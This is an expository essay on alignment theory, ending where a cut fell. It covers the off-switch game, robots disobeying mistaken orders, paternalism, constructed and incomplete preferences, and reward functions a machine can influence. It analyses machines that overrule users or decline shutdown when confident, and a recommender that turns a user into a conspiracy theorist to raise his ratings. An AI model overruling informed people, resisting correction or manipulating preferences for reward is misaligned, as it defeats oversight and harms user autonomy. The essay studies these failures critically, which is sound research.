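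A machine might neither maximise expected utility nor update its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule. Designers may want it to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, and such a machine will sometimes refuse information because the information could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so real machines will approximate it. According to Neth, if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some decision in which it would be rational to turn down free information. This is enough to defeat a proof meant to cover every case, but it doesn't show how often a machine would face such a decision. A machine whose updates were nearly right might face one very rarely.

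Neth's other argument concerns misleading signals, which are common. Alice may lie about what she wants, deceive herself, or answer strategically. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her, again with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking an infallible Alice first is worth 40.5. Asking gains so little that Rob should book without asking if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time.

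Rob values information throughout this example, as Good's theorem requires. If Rob could hear her answer and remain free to ignore it, listening would never do harm. With an error rate of 2 percent, though, Rob would make the booking regardless of her answer, so the answer would be worthless. Deferring means being bound by her answer, and Good's theorem does not show that this is worthwhile. A machine can therefore value information and still not let anyone stop it.

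The threshold is so low partly because Alice gains 45 on average if she likes the hotel and loses only 5 if she doesn't. The inequality derived from Wängberg and colleagues gives a higher threshold when the possible loss is large. If an action has a 99 percent chance of gaining 1 point and a 1 percent chance of losing 50, acting is still worth 0.49 on average, but the robot should defer to a human who errs up to 34 percent of the time. This weakens one of Neth's illustrations, in which a confident machine carries out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that recognized how bad that might be would have good reason to ask first. It will go ahead only if it is extremely sure that people won't mind, or if it underestimates how much they would.

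Both of those depend on the machine's prior, and this is where Neth's criticism is strongest. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, because an uncertain machine would defer and let people correct it. Once people can send misleading signals, a machine with a reasonable prior will ignore those signals only when it should, but one with a strange prior may ignore them when it shouldn't. Designers who can't specify the right reward function have no obvious reason to expect they can specify the right prior over reward functions.

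A machine built to assume that people never send misleading signals would always defer to them, even when they were mistaken. Neth doubts that anyone would use it for important work, since a machine that does not allow for people misstating their preferences would do badly at any task that involves negotiation. Proponents therefore face a dilemma, because assumptions strong enough to prove that a machine will always defer may be false of real machines, and the proof fails if they are weakened too far. Neth allows that some assumptions in between may be both realistic and strong enough, but nobody has found them yet.

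## When should an assistant disobey a person who misjudges what they want?

An off switch lets a person stop a machine, but most of the time she gives it orders, and some of them will be mistakes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, calculated what she gains if the machine sometimes disobeys her.

### Orders as evidence

In each round of the model, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else. Every action a has a list of features φ(a), and its value to her is the weighted sum θ · φ(a). She knows the weights and is noisily rational. An obedient robot always follows the order. An inferring robot estimates θ from all her orders so far and takes the action that scores best under its estimate. The inferring robot's autonomy advantage is the average amount it gains over obedience:

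Δ = E[θ · φ(robot's action) − θ · φ(her order)].

Suppose a woman orders coffee or tea each morning by pressing one of two buttons, and presses the wrong one 20 percent of the time. A robot that always obeys the button serves the right drink on 80 percent of mornings. Another robot infers her preference from all her presses, starting with even odds. After she has pressed coffee nine times and tea once, it puts the odds that she prefers coffee at 65,536 to 1. It therefore serves coffee even when she presses tea, and over time it is right nearly every morning.

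Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that updates correctly by Bayes' rule never does worse on average than one that always obeys a person. As its estimate of θ improves, the robot comes to follow her orders only when they are the best available. Complete obedience is optimal only if she never makes a mistake. The less rational she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly from her noisier orders.

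The simulations used ten actions and ten features, with all weights and features drawn from normal distributions. Rationality was 0.5 in the formula above (the paper uses the inverse and gives it as 2). The inferring robot earned more than the obedient one and approached the greatest possible advantage, while obeying less and less. A rough calculation from these settings puts the average value of the best action at about 4.7 and that of the action she orders at about 3.2, so inference can add at most about 1.5 per order.

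These gains depend on her mistakes scattering around the true θ. Suppose tea is worth 1 point more to her than coffee, but she believes the opposite. If her choices are as noisy as in the simulations, she orders coffee on 62 percent of mornings and tea by accident on the other 38 percent, and an obedient robot serves whatever she orders. The inferring robot learns her false belief, treats her tea orders as mistakes and serves coffee every day, which leaves her worse off than the obedient robot would.

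### How the robot's model affects its obedience

Robots that infer θ in different ways differ in how readily they obey. Suppose the robot starts 90 percent sure that the woman prefers coffee, and she first orders tea. A Bayesian robot compares 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for coffee with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for tea, and serves coffee. A maximum-likelihood robot ignores its prior and picks whichever θ makes her orders most probable, so it serves tea. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood robot obeys a first order whenever any other inferring robot would.

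The maximum-likelihood robot also copes better with a wrong estimate of her rationality. If the Bayesian robot thought she pressed the right button 95 percent of the time, it would compare 0.045 with 0.095 and serve tea. The maximum-likelihood robot would serve tea either way. In the noisily rational formula, only the product of β and θ affects her choices, so a wrong β rescales all the estimated weights without changing which action scores best. Similarly, Milli and Dragan find in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a robot that takes people's behaviour literally is more robust to errors in its model of people than one that assumes they are trying to teach it.

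Leaving out a relevant feature does more damage than including an irrelevant one. A robot that scores music only by its loudness can only conclude that the listener wants it as loud or as quiet as possible. Medium volume is never the best choice, whatever weight the robot gives loudness, so it will never obey an order for medium volume. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, but eventually reached the full advantage over an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

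They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should almost always find that it would have. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is clearly below one, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to use its own estimate. In the simulations, this check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm those of the others.

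However, the check can miss small omissions. For the ordered action to be the best of ten, the weights must satisfy nine comparisons, which is always possible with nine or more adjustable weights. A robot that lacked one of the ten features would therefore always pass. The check also cannot detect when a person is wrong about θ, because her orders make sense under the θ she believes in.

### Means, predictions and ends

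Suppose a woman orders her robot, Rob, to book the night train to a meeting in Vienna. Rob estimates that the train is worth 6 points to her and a morning flight 10. They might disagree for any of these reasons:

- Means: she has misread the timetable, and the train arrives after the meeting.
- Prediction: the train arrives on time and she expects to sleep well on it, but she slept badly on her last five night trains.
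- Ends: she knows she will sleep badly, but she has decided to stop flying because of the emissions.

Quartz's *To avoid disaster we must teach robots to disobey us* gives another example of a disagreement over means. A driver tells a robot car to back up when doing so could hurt a dog. The driver and the car share the goal of keeping the dog safe.

Rob receives the same order in all three train examples and calculates the same loss of 4 points. At the noise level used in the simulations, a person choosing between these two options picks the worse one 12 percent of the time. The model has only one true θ, so if Rob's estimate of it is right, her order counts as a slip whether she misread a timetable, misjudged how she would sleep, or acted on a principle.

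A defender of the model could reply that in the emissions example Rob is wrong about θ and can learn from her orders. Suppose Rob gives a 5 percent chance to the possibility that avoiding a flight is worth 8 extra points to her, which would make the train worth 14 instead of 6. Her order to book the train raises this chance to 28 percent. The train's average value is then 8.2, still less than the flight's 10, so Rob books the flight. If Rob tells her that she will sleep badly on the train and she repeats the order, the chance rises to 74 percent and the train's average value to 11.9, so Rob books the train.

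This works only if emissions are among Rob's features. Otherwise, Rob counts every repetition as another slip. And a woman who doesn't believe the warning about her sleep will also repeat the order, so Rob would wrongly conclude that she objects to flying.

The designer also has to decide what θ stands for. If it stands for how pleasant the trip is, refusing to fly is a mistake, but if it stands for whatever she persistently chooses, her optimism about sleeping on trains is not a mistake. In a footnote to *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell explains that "knowing" a reward function means acting as if one knows it, as people know the difference between the sounds of "cat" and "cut" without being able to state the rule. This definition covers someone who can't explain why she likes trains, but it doesn't help with the poor sleeper, who acts exactly as she would if she knew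 that she slept well on them.

Designers could model her beliefs separately from her goals. Milli and colleagues mention work by Owain Evans and others that allows for false beliefs. A misread timetable would then count as a false belief, and a refusal to fly as a goal. But Rob would still have to work out which one explains her order, since the order alone is consistent with both.

### Soft and hard paternalism

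Philosophers who write about paternalism separate some of these cases. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a person's choice is not substantially voluntary, for example because she is misinformed, drunk or a small child, or when interference is needed to find out whether it is voluntary. Hard paternalism also permits interference with informed, voluntary choices. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg, a legal philosopher, as an opponent of the hard kind. He thinks preventing self-harm is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition when the self-harm is not substantially voluntary, but never when it is voluntary, because each person is sovereign over her own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects people's means, from strong paternalism, which corrects their ends.

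John Stuart Mill argued that a passer-by may hold back a man who is about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe, because the man does not want to fall into the river. For the same reason, a soft paternalist would let Rob delay booking a train that arrives too late. Once Rob has shown the poor sleeper her record, though, her choice is informed and Rob should book the train. Only a hard paternalist could justify making the woman who objects to flying travel by plane. Some AI developers favour a similar rule. Under the model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), an assistant should make risks clear and then respect the person's choice, because she has to live with the consequences.

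A simple test case from the off-switch paper is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would keep the off switch from her because her reasoning is limited, but say this argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Milli and colleagues similarly contrast an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow with a child who turns on manual mode by accident.

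A soft paternalist would agree about all of these passengers, because a toddler cannot make a substantially voluntary choice about driving. The car can still treat her crying as evidence that something is wrong and pull over, without letting her control the car.

The off-switch game and soft paternalism lead to different actions when a competent adult on her way to a medical appointment tells a self-driving car to take her home instead. In the off-switch game, a robot defers only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it does. Suppose a toddler is wrong half the time and the adult 5 percent of the time. A car that is 97 percent confident that the appointment is good for its passenger will overrule them both, because it has only a 3 percent chance of being wrong. A soft paternalist would make sure that the adult understands what she is giving up, and then take her home. In the game, the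 adult and the toddler differ only in how often they are wrong, so the car will overrule more adults as it becomes more confident.

### Autonomy as part of the reward

Designers could try to prevent this by making autonomy part of θ. Suppose the passenger gets k extra points whenever the car leaves the decision to her. As in the earlier ±u example, the appointment is worth +u with probability p and −u otherwise, and she decides wrongly with probability e. Deferring is now worth (p − e)u + k and acting is worth (2p − 1)u, so the car defers when

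k > (p + e − 1)u.

With p = 0.97 and e = 0.05, the right side is 0.02u. If k is 1, the car obeys the adult when u is below 50 and overrules her when more is at stake. A fixed bonus therefore protects her minor decisions but not the most important ones, such as refusing surgery, which people most want to make for themselves.

A bonus that grows with the stakes works better. If k is 0.2u, the car always obeys anyone who is wrong less than 20 percent of the time, however confident it is, but it still overrules the toddler once it is more than 70 percent confident. This rule comes close to the soft paternalist's threshold of competence.

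But this threshold depends on how often a person is wrong according to the machine's estimate of θ, not on whether her choices are informed and voluntary. If Rob does not understand the woman's objection to flying, Rob will count her as wrong every time she refuses a flight. Her apparent error rate for these decisions will be close to 100 percent, so the bonus will not protect her autonomy, although people whose aims a machine misunderstands need that protection most.

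Putting autonomy into the reward also lets an assistant trade it against other goods. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, puts explicit numbers on such trades. On important decisions, an assistant loses 8 points for making the decision or strongly pushing one option, 4 for subtly steering the user, 2 for failing to say that the decision is the user's, and 2 for failing to say that it is important. An assistant that steers subtly and makes both omissions therefore loses as many points as one that decides for the user. Such trades may be acceptable in a benchmark, but many opponents of paternalism reject them altogether. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) describes the argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its overall consequences are bad. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill, one utilitarian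 and the other based on the absolute value of free choice. He points out that the utilitarian one can support only a presumption against interference. A term in a reward function can't support more than that either, because a large enough gain elsewhere will always outweigh it.

The machine would also have to learn how much autonomy matters to her from the same behaviour that reveals everything else about θ. It could conclude that she overrates making her own decisions and overrule her on that too. Or it could collect the bonus by asking her to decide trivial things all day. Designers could avoid these problems with a fixed rule that the machine must obey informed orders about her own life. But the machine would then sometimes have to pass up an action it expected to give them both more reward, which no player in an assistance game has a reason to do.

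### Obeying and overruling

Obedience is easiest to defend when the machine's model is incomplete, and Milli and colleagues think it almost certain that models of human preferences will be wrong. They want robots eventually to decide intelligently when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until then. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope lists and replies to the standard objections to hard paternalism, some of which also apply to machines. One is that people are usually the best judges of their own interests. The woman knows why she avoids flying, for example, but Rob may not. Another is that people develop by making choices, as the learners in the assistive bandit did when the machine let them try different arms. Scale also matters, because one person's misjudgment mostly affects her own life, but if a company builds a mistaken model of people into millions of assistants, they will all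 overrule their users in the same wrong way.

The best-judge argument is weaker when she is predicting her own experience. If she has slept badly on five night trains, her record may well be a better guide to how she will sleep on the next one than her optimism. That is a good reason for Rob to show her the record, but once she has seen it, he would need a further argument to overrule her.

The case for overruling a person is strongest when her order would defeat her own purpose, the damage would be permanent, and there is no time to warn her. For example, a car should refuse to reverse over a dog when its driver forgot to look. The case is also strong when she has asked in advance to be overruled. Suppose an office worker like those in the Amsterdam snack experiment tells an assistant on Monday to bring her fruit on Friday, whatever she says then. On Friday she asks for chocolate. The assistant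 must disobey one of the two orders, so it cannot choose between them by following a rule of obedience.

One might let the person's own judgment decide. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any choices. They argue that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein separates three kinds of case. Some people have clear preferences and need help satisfying them, like the woman who misread the timetable. Others struggle with self-control, like the office worker who asked for fruit, if she regards her Friday craving as a weakness. The standard can justify intervening in both of these cases. It gives no single answer in the third kind, where the person would be content with any of several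 outcomes or the nudge itself shapes what she prefers afterwards.

The toddler has no considered judgment about preschool yet, so the car can rely only on what she will think when she is older. The adult who wanted to go home might be grateful next week that the car took her to the appointment. But if she would have been just as content had it taken her home, her gratitude is no evidence that the car was right to overrule her. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which proposes designing AI systems to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated preferences and who has the standing to define flourishing.

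Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about a patient called Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation. His doctor can draw his attention to the benefits or to the drawbacks, and whichever way she steers him, he will be happy with his decision and think the alternative would have been worse. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein's book switches between two readings of this standard. In a passage quoted by Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sugden contrasts the judgment implied by a preference Thomas already has but has not expressed with the judgment he makes afterwards, when he will approve of whatever the doctor did. An unexpressed preference would settle the matter if Thomas had one, but Sugden thinks the idea of such latent preferences has no basis in psychology.

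## If preferences are constructed, what does the reward parameter refer to?

If Sugden is right that Thomas has no latent preference about his operation, a machine in the doctor's place would have nothing to discover. The constructed-preference objection is that for some questions no θ exists. In those cases, the wording of the question, the order of the options and the surroundings produce the answer, so the answer is not evidence of a preference the person already had.

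More data does not help in such a case. Suppose that 75 percent of the time, the man choosing paint for his hallway picks whichever of two greys he sees first. A machine that always shows him the light grey first, and uses the noisily rational formula with β = 1, will infer that light grey is worth 1.1 points more to him than dark grey. A machine that always shows him the dark grey first will infer the opposite, and one that shuffles the order will infer that he is indifferent. Ten thousand more answers would make each machine's estimate more precise without bringing the three estimates closer together.

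The usual corrections for random noise do not remove this kind of error, as Wu notes about the training data for language models.

The objection does not apply to every preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts people's ratings of AI outputs by how informative they are. Someone who gives very different ratings to a routine greeting has no view and answers only because the task requires it. Constructed preferences carry some information about which considerations a person weighs. Genuine preferences stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and they predict what the person does. People probably have a genuine preference when they compare a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one, but may not when they judge political neutrality or harm.

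Using two datasets of human ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing those raters also changed whose opinions were counted, so the shift does not prove that their answers expressed no real preference.

### The case against a single number

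Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a broader case against treating a reward function as a representation of what people value. They call their target preferentism and divide it into four theses:

- People roughly maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
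- To be aligned with one person, an AI system should maximize the satisfaction of her preferences.
- To be aligned with several people, it should maximize the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

An assistance game with one human relies on the first three.

These assumptions are common. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for values, 79 percent never explained what they meant by values, and 87 percent used utility maximization. It also classed 53 percent as treating values as static, but its annotators agreed on that question only 51 percent of the time, so this figure is much less certain.

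One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections to standard reward functions is that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a woman spends Friday evening at home. Staying in was wrong if she had promised to visit a friend and fine otherwise, but the state is the same in both cases unless the designer has recorded the promise in it. Designers can do that, but they have to think in advance of every kind of history that might matter.

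Preferences also leave out the reasons behind them. A machine may learn that a woman prefers the night train to a flight, but whether she would accept a long drive instead depends on why. She might if she is afraid of flying, but might not if she objects to the emissions. A defender can reply that θ could assign weights to features such as emissions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that many values are too complex to be such features. For example, judging whether an action was helpful requires working out what the person being helped was trying to do. Their argument is weaker here, because a feature can be the output of a complicated procedure.

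### Choices that no ranking fits

A reward function gives every option a number, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. Her preferences are then incomplete, and the two options are incommensurable.

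Philosophers distinguish this condition from indifference with the small improvement test. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture, and one in Lisbon, which is cheaper. Suppose a traveller prefers neither, and the Lisbon hotel then cuts its price by 20 euros. If the two trips had been equally good, the discount would make her choose Lisbon, so if she is still torn, they were incommensurable.

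Now suppose she has to book something and picks at random whenever she is torn. The table shows her choices in a made-up case and the predictions of the noisily rational formula when fitted to an equal number of each comparison.

| Comparison | Her choices | Prediction of the best-fitting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon over Barcelona | 50% | 32% |
| Discounted Lisbon over Barcelona | 50% | 68% |
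| Discounted Lisbon over Lisbon | 99% | 81% |

No single ranking fits her three answers. Her first two imply that both Lisbon trips are equal to Barcelona, and therefore to each other, but her third puts the discounted trip far ahead. All three predictions are wrong, and more data will not improve them.

Some philosophers would say that the traveller has a ranking but doesn't know it. Wang reports that this is a minority view, and considers Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. The student would have found the choice hard even if he had known exactly what each option would achieve. If the minority is right, θ exists, and only the assumption that the person knows θ fails.

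Another defence of complete rankings is that anyone without one can be exploited. Suppose the traveller holds the discounted Lisbon trip. She swaps it for Barcelona, since she prefers neither, then swaps Barcelona for the full-price Lisbon trip for the same reason, and has lost 20 euros. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Rational people therefore need not have complete preferences. This conclusion contradicts Wang's accusation that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat incommensurability as a form of bounded rationality.

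*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, arguing that if Isaiah Berlin is right that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Berlin's claim alone does not establish this because, as Wang points out, incommensurability is a relation between options, not between the goals behind them. For example, a shopper may be able to rank every basket of apples and oranges even though the two fruits differ in kind.

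### Two rankings and a shifting weight

Designers can fit the traveller's choices by modelling her with more than one utility function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a person with two, balanced by a weight that varies between occasions. Suppose Barcelona scores 10 for architecture and 0 for savings, Lisbon scores the reverse, and the discount adds 0.5 to Lisbon's savings score. If the weight on architecture averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, she picks the discounted Lisbon trip over Barcelona only 55 percent of the time. But she practically always picks it over the full-price Lisbon trip, because the two differ only in price.

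A machine that allowed for only one utility function would mistake this variation for irrationality. A machine that is certain of a person's utility has no reason to defer to her if she makes mistakes, so forcing a rational person to choose can make the machine stop deferring to her. The paper restores deference by letting her say that she can't compare the options, and by replacing the single payoff with a list of payoffs, one for each utility. If she is rational, no alternative is then better than deferring according to every one of her utilities.

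This repair is only partial. When one option is better for architecture and the other for savings, the machine has no basis for recommending either, and most real choices involve some trade-off. Wang gives the extreme example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Nobody would find this choice hard, but a method that compares options one dimension at a time cannot rule out the cake, because the cake is better in one respect. Designers could limit how much weight each dimension can get, but then someone has to decide which weights are reasonable.

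### Taking "money" for an answer

A machine's assumptions about how well people know θ also affect which questions it asks. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagines a machine that asks someone what she really wants. She says "money" and, when it asks if she is sure, says yes.

A machine that believes she knows θ has little reason to ask anything else. Suppose it starts 10 percent confident that money is all she wants, and expects this answer from 95 percent of people who want only money and 5 percent of everyone else. Her first answer raises its confidence to 68 percent. If it treats her confirmation as independent, equally strong evidence, its confidence rises to 98 percent, and it starts maximizing her money.

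The machine could instead believe that she has only partial models of what she wants, each reliable in familiar situations. Both her answers would then come from the same model, in which money buys things and nobody hates her for having it, so her confirmation would give the machine almost no new information. The machine would go on to test cases in which the things that usually accompany money are missing. It might ask whether she would still want the money if she couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised her.

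Armstrong does not claim that the second machine will get the right answer, because it may still combine her partial models into a single θ badly. He also thinks that assuming people know θ is harmless in many circumstances. Designers could keep that assumption and use a better human model, in which people know what they want but describe it imprecisely. This would be enough if she already had an opinion about the strange cases and hadn't mentioned it. But if she forms her opinion only when the machine describes a world where money is useless, the machine's questions have helped to create θ, and different questions might have created a different one.

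### Adding context to θ

One way to keep θ is to let the reward depend on context, as in R(s, c; θ), where c stands for the circumstances. A snack can then be worth more to a hungry person than to a full one without contradiction. This preserves the assumption that θ exists, because with enough contexts some θ will fit any set of answers.

Doing so makes θ less meaningful. According to this θ, the man in the hallway wants light grey if he sees it first and dark grey if he sees that first. Hunger is a good reason to value a snack more, and the order of two paint cards is a poor reason to value a colour, but both are just values of c, and his choices don't show which is the good reason. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, but they think a machine should not learn variation that merely follows the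 wording or the order of presentation.

The machine also has more to learn. Ten yes-or-no features of the circumstances give 1,024 contexts, and the machine can't use a choice in one context to learn about the others unless the designer assumes how they are related. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may like apples better, but if the utility function can take any form, her purchases also fit caring only about buying exactly ten apples followed by two oranges.

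A machine that adds up rewards across contexts also has an incentive to steer her towards those where reward is easy to earn. Suppose a holiday plan earns 5 points when she asks for something restful and 2 when she asks for something memorable, because restful holidays are easier to plan. The machine then gains 3 points by persuading her to ask for a restful holiday instead of a memorable one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that uncertainty about the utility function, as in an assistance game, might prevent this.

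### Dispositions in place of preferences

θ could instead describe how a person constructs preferences. Before anyone shows the man the paint cards, he is already disposed to favour the first one he sees. That is a fact about him, and a machine that varies the order can discover it, so more data helps again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch a richer model of this kind, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides.

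But a machine that knew all his dispositions would still not know which grey to buy. It could predict what he would choose after seeing either card first, but it would not know which card it ought to show him first. A reward function has to rank the outcomes, whereas his dispositions only determine what he would do under each condition. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that once a model explicitly represents changes in preference, the target of alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. The target could be whatever a person would want on reflection, but that proposal has its own difficulties.

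Dispositions are also hard to identify, because the machine has to learn a person's aims and her errors together. In the noisily rational formula, someone with β = 1 makes the same choices as someone with exactly the opposite values and β = −1, who usually picks what she considers worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result that a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such absurd ones.

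They suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, so that many mistakes come from saving effort. This assumption makes it implausible that someone systematically chooses what she considers worse. It also gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. Giving them more weight may not always be wise, since people in the kidney-allocation study were less consistent when they took longer, perhaps because those cases were harder.

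### A useful fiction

Perhaps θ does not have to refer to anything. An engineer can treat it as a convenient summary of someone's choices in one task and judge it by how well it predicts those choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for this use. People who are buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. A system confined to such a task does limited damage if its reward function is slightly wrong.

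Choices can be informative. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared what people's choices revealed about their preferences with what their written prompts revealed. As few as two choices had as much predictive value as a prompt. The advantage of choices was larger for people who showed more Allais-type patterns, which violate expected utility theory, so a record of choices can be a good guide even to people whom the theory describes badly. Participants often preferred the less accurate method.

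Treating θ as a fiction avoids the question of whether it exists, but gives up much of what the model was meant to prove. A "provably beneficial" machine would be one that does well as measured by a summary of a person's choices that its designers found convenient. The argument for the off switch also weakens, because it relied on the person knowing θ better than the machine does. If θ only summarizes her past choices, a machine that has stored them all may know it better than she does.

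A narrow task does not make the fiction safe either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list trip planning as a suitable task, but no ranking fits a traveller who is torn between Lisbon and Barcelona. Wang thinks it would be entirely appropriate for her to pick arbitrarily, so the fiction does little harm in her case. Someone deciding whether to emigrate has more at stake, and an assistant that scored both countries would base its advice on a trade-off between freedom and security that the person has never made.

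## If preferences change, which ones should the assistant serve?

Emigrating may change what a person values. After ten years in a richer but less free country, she may care less about politics and be content to have given up some freedom for more wealth, which she would once have refused to do. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks whether someone in this position should choose by the values she has now or by those she can expect to have after moving. An assistant that advises her faces the same question, and its advice may also affect which values she ends up with.

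This question does not arise in an ordinary assistance game, because θ never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Russell co-wrote, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let θ change and let the machine change it. They compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count and find fault with all of them.

### A model in which θ can change

Their model is the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It consists of:

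- S, the states of the world, and A, the machine's actions.
- Θ, the reward parameters the person could have. Each θ covers everything that affects how she rates an outcome, including her beliefs and moods.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of the next state of the world and the next θ, given the present ones and the machine's action.
- R(s, a; θ), the rating that she would give to action a in state s if her parameter were θ.

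The machine is the only player in this model. It knows the person's θ and how its actions will change θ, so the model has none of the uncertainty that assistance games were built to handle. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because any remaining problem cannot come from ignorance of what people want.

A person with one θ can also rate events that will happen when she has another. For example, before anyone manipulates her, she can object to a future in which she is happily manipulated. Each step therefore has one rating for each value of θ, and these ratings may conflict. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy has the highest total rating under every θ the person could reach. Not every change of preference creates this ambiguity. A passenger's taste in films may change during a flight, but she always wants the plane to land safely.

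An engineer could represent changing preferences without a new model by adding θ to the state of an ordinary MDP and writing the reward as R(s, θ, a). This describes the change, but it doesn't determine which of the person's preferences should count. The natural reading is that the reward at each step depends only on the person's θ at that time, which ignores their earlier and later preferences. If the engineer wants those to count too, she must specify which ones and how much weight each gets.

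Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole history can be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process. The state records everything that has happened so far, and the machine receives the rule's score at the end. This works whether the rule uses only the person's original preferences or only their final ones, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

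In the paper's main example, an assistant can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His ratings are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original outlook | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the machine adds up the ratings Bob gives each step at the time. The first piece of content scores −100, because he still has his original outlook when he sees it. Every later piece scores 100. Over H steps, showing the content every time totals 100H − 200, and doing nothing totals 10H. Doing nothing has the higher total over two steps (20 to 0), but showing the content has the higher total over three steps (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100).

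By Bob's original ratings, ten steps of conspiracy content are worth −1,000 and ten steps of nothing are worth 100. By his ratings as a conspiracy theorist, they are worth 1,000 and −1,000 respectively. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The machine has converted Bob because converts give higher ratings. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have a similar incentive, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

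Adding up momentary ratings makes sense only if both versions of Bob use the same scale, and neither has any reason to. Someone who defends adding them could say that Bob's numbers must be wrong, because he would rate the first step much lower if becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad for him. Over ten steps, any rating below −800 for the first step would be enough to stop the machine. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings until the total favored the change again, and the two versions could keep adjusting their ratings this way forever.

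The paper's appendix has a case where summing the ratings favors influence even though both selves prefer inaction. The uninfluenced self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, constant inaction totals 50. Influencing the person until the last step and then stopping totals 185, because the influenced self rates everything higher. Subtracting 20 from all the influenced self's ratings changes neither self's preferences but reduces the second plan's total to 5.

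Carroll and colleagues would respect the person's judgment even if someone objected that her influenced self is happier and that a good assistant would make people happier. Both of her selves could take that happiness into account, and both still prefer inaction.

The same numbers also describe a case that many people would judge differently from Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energized she will want the trainer to keep nudging her, even when she is tired. If it is right to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no rule based only on the numbers can get both cases right. A designer could account for whatever distinguishes the cases, but would first have to identify it, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could list such differences for an open-ended assistant.

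### Planning less far ahead

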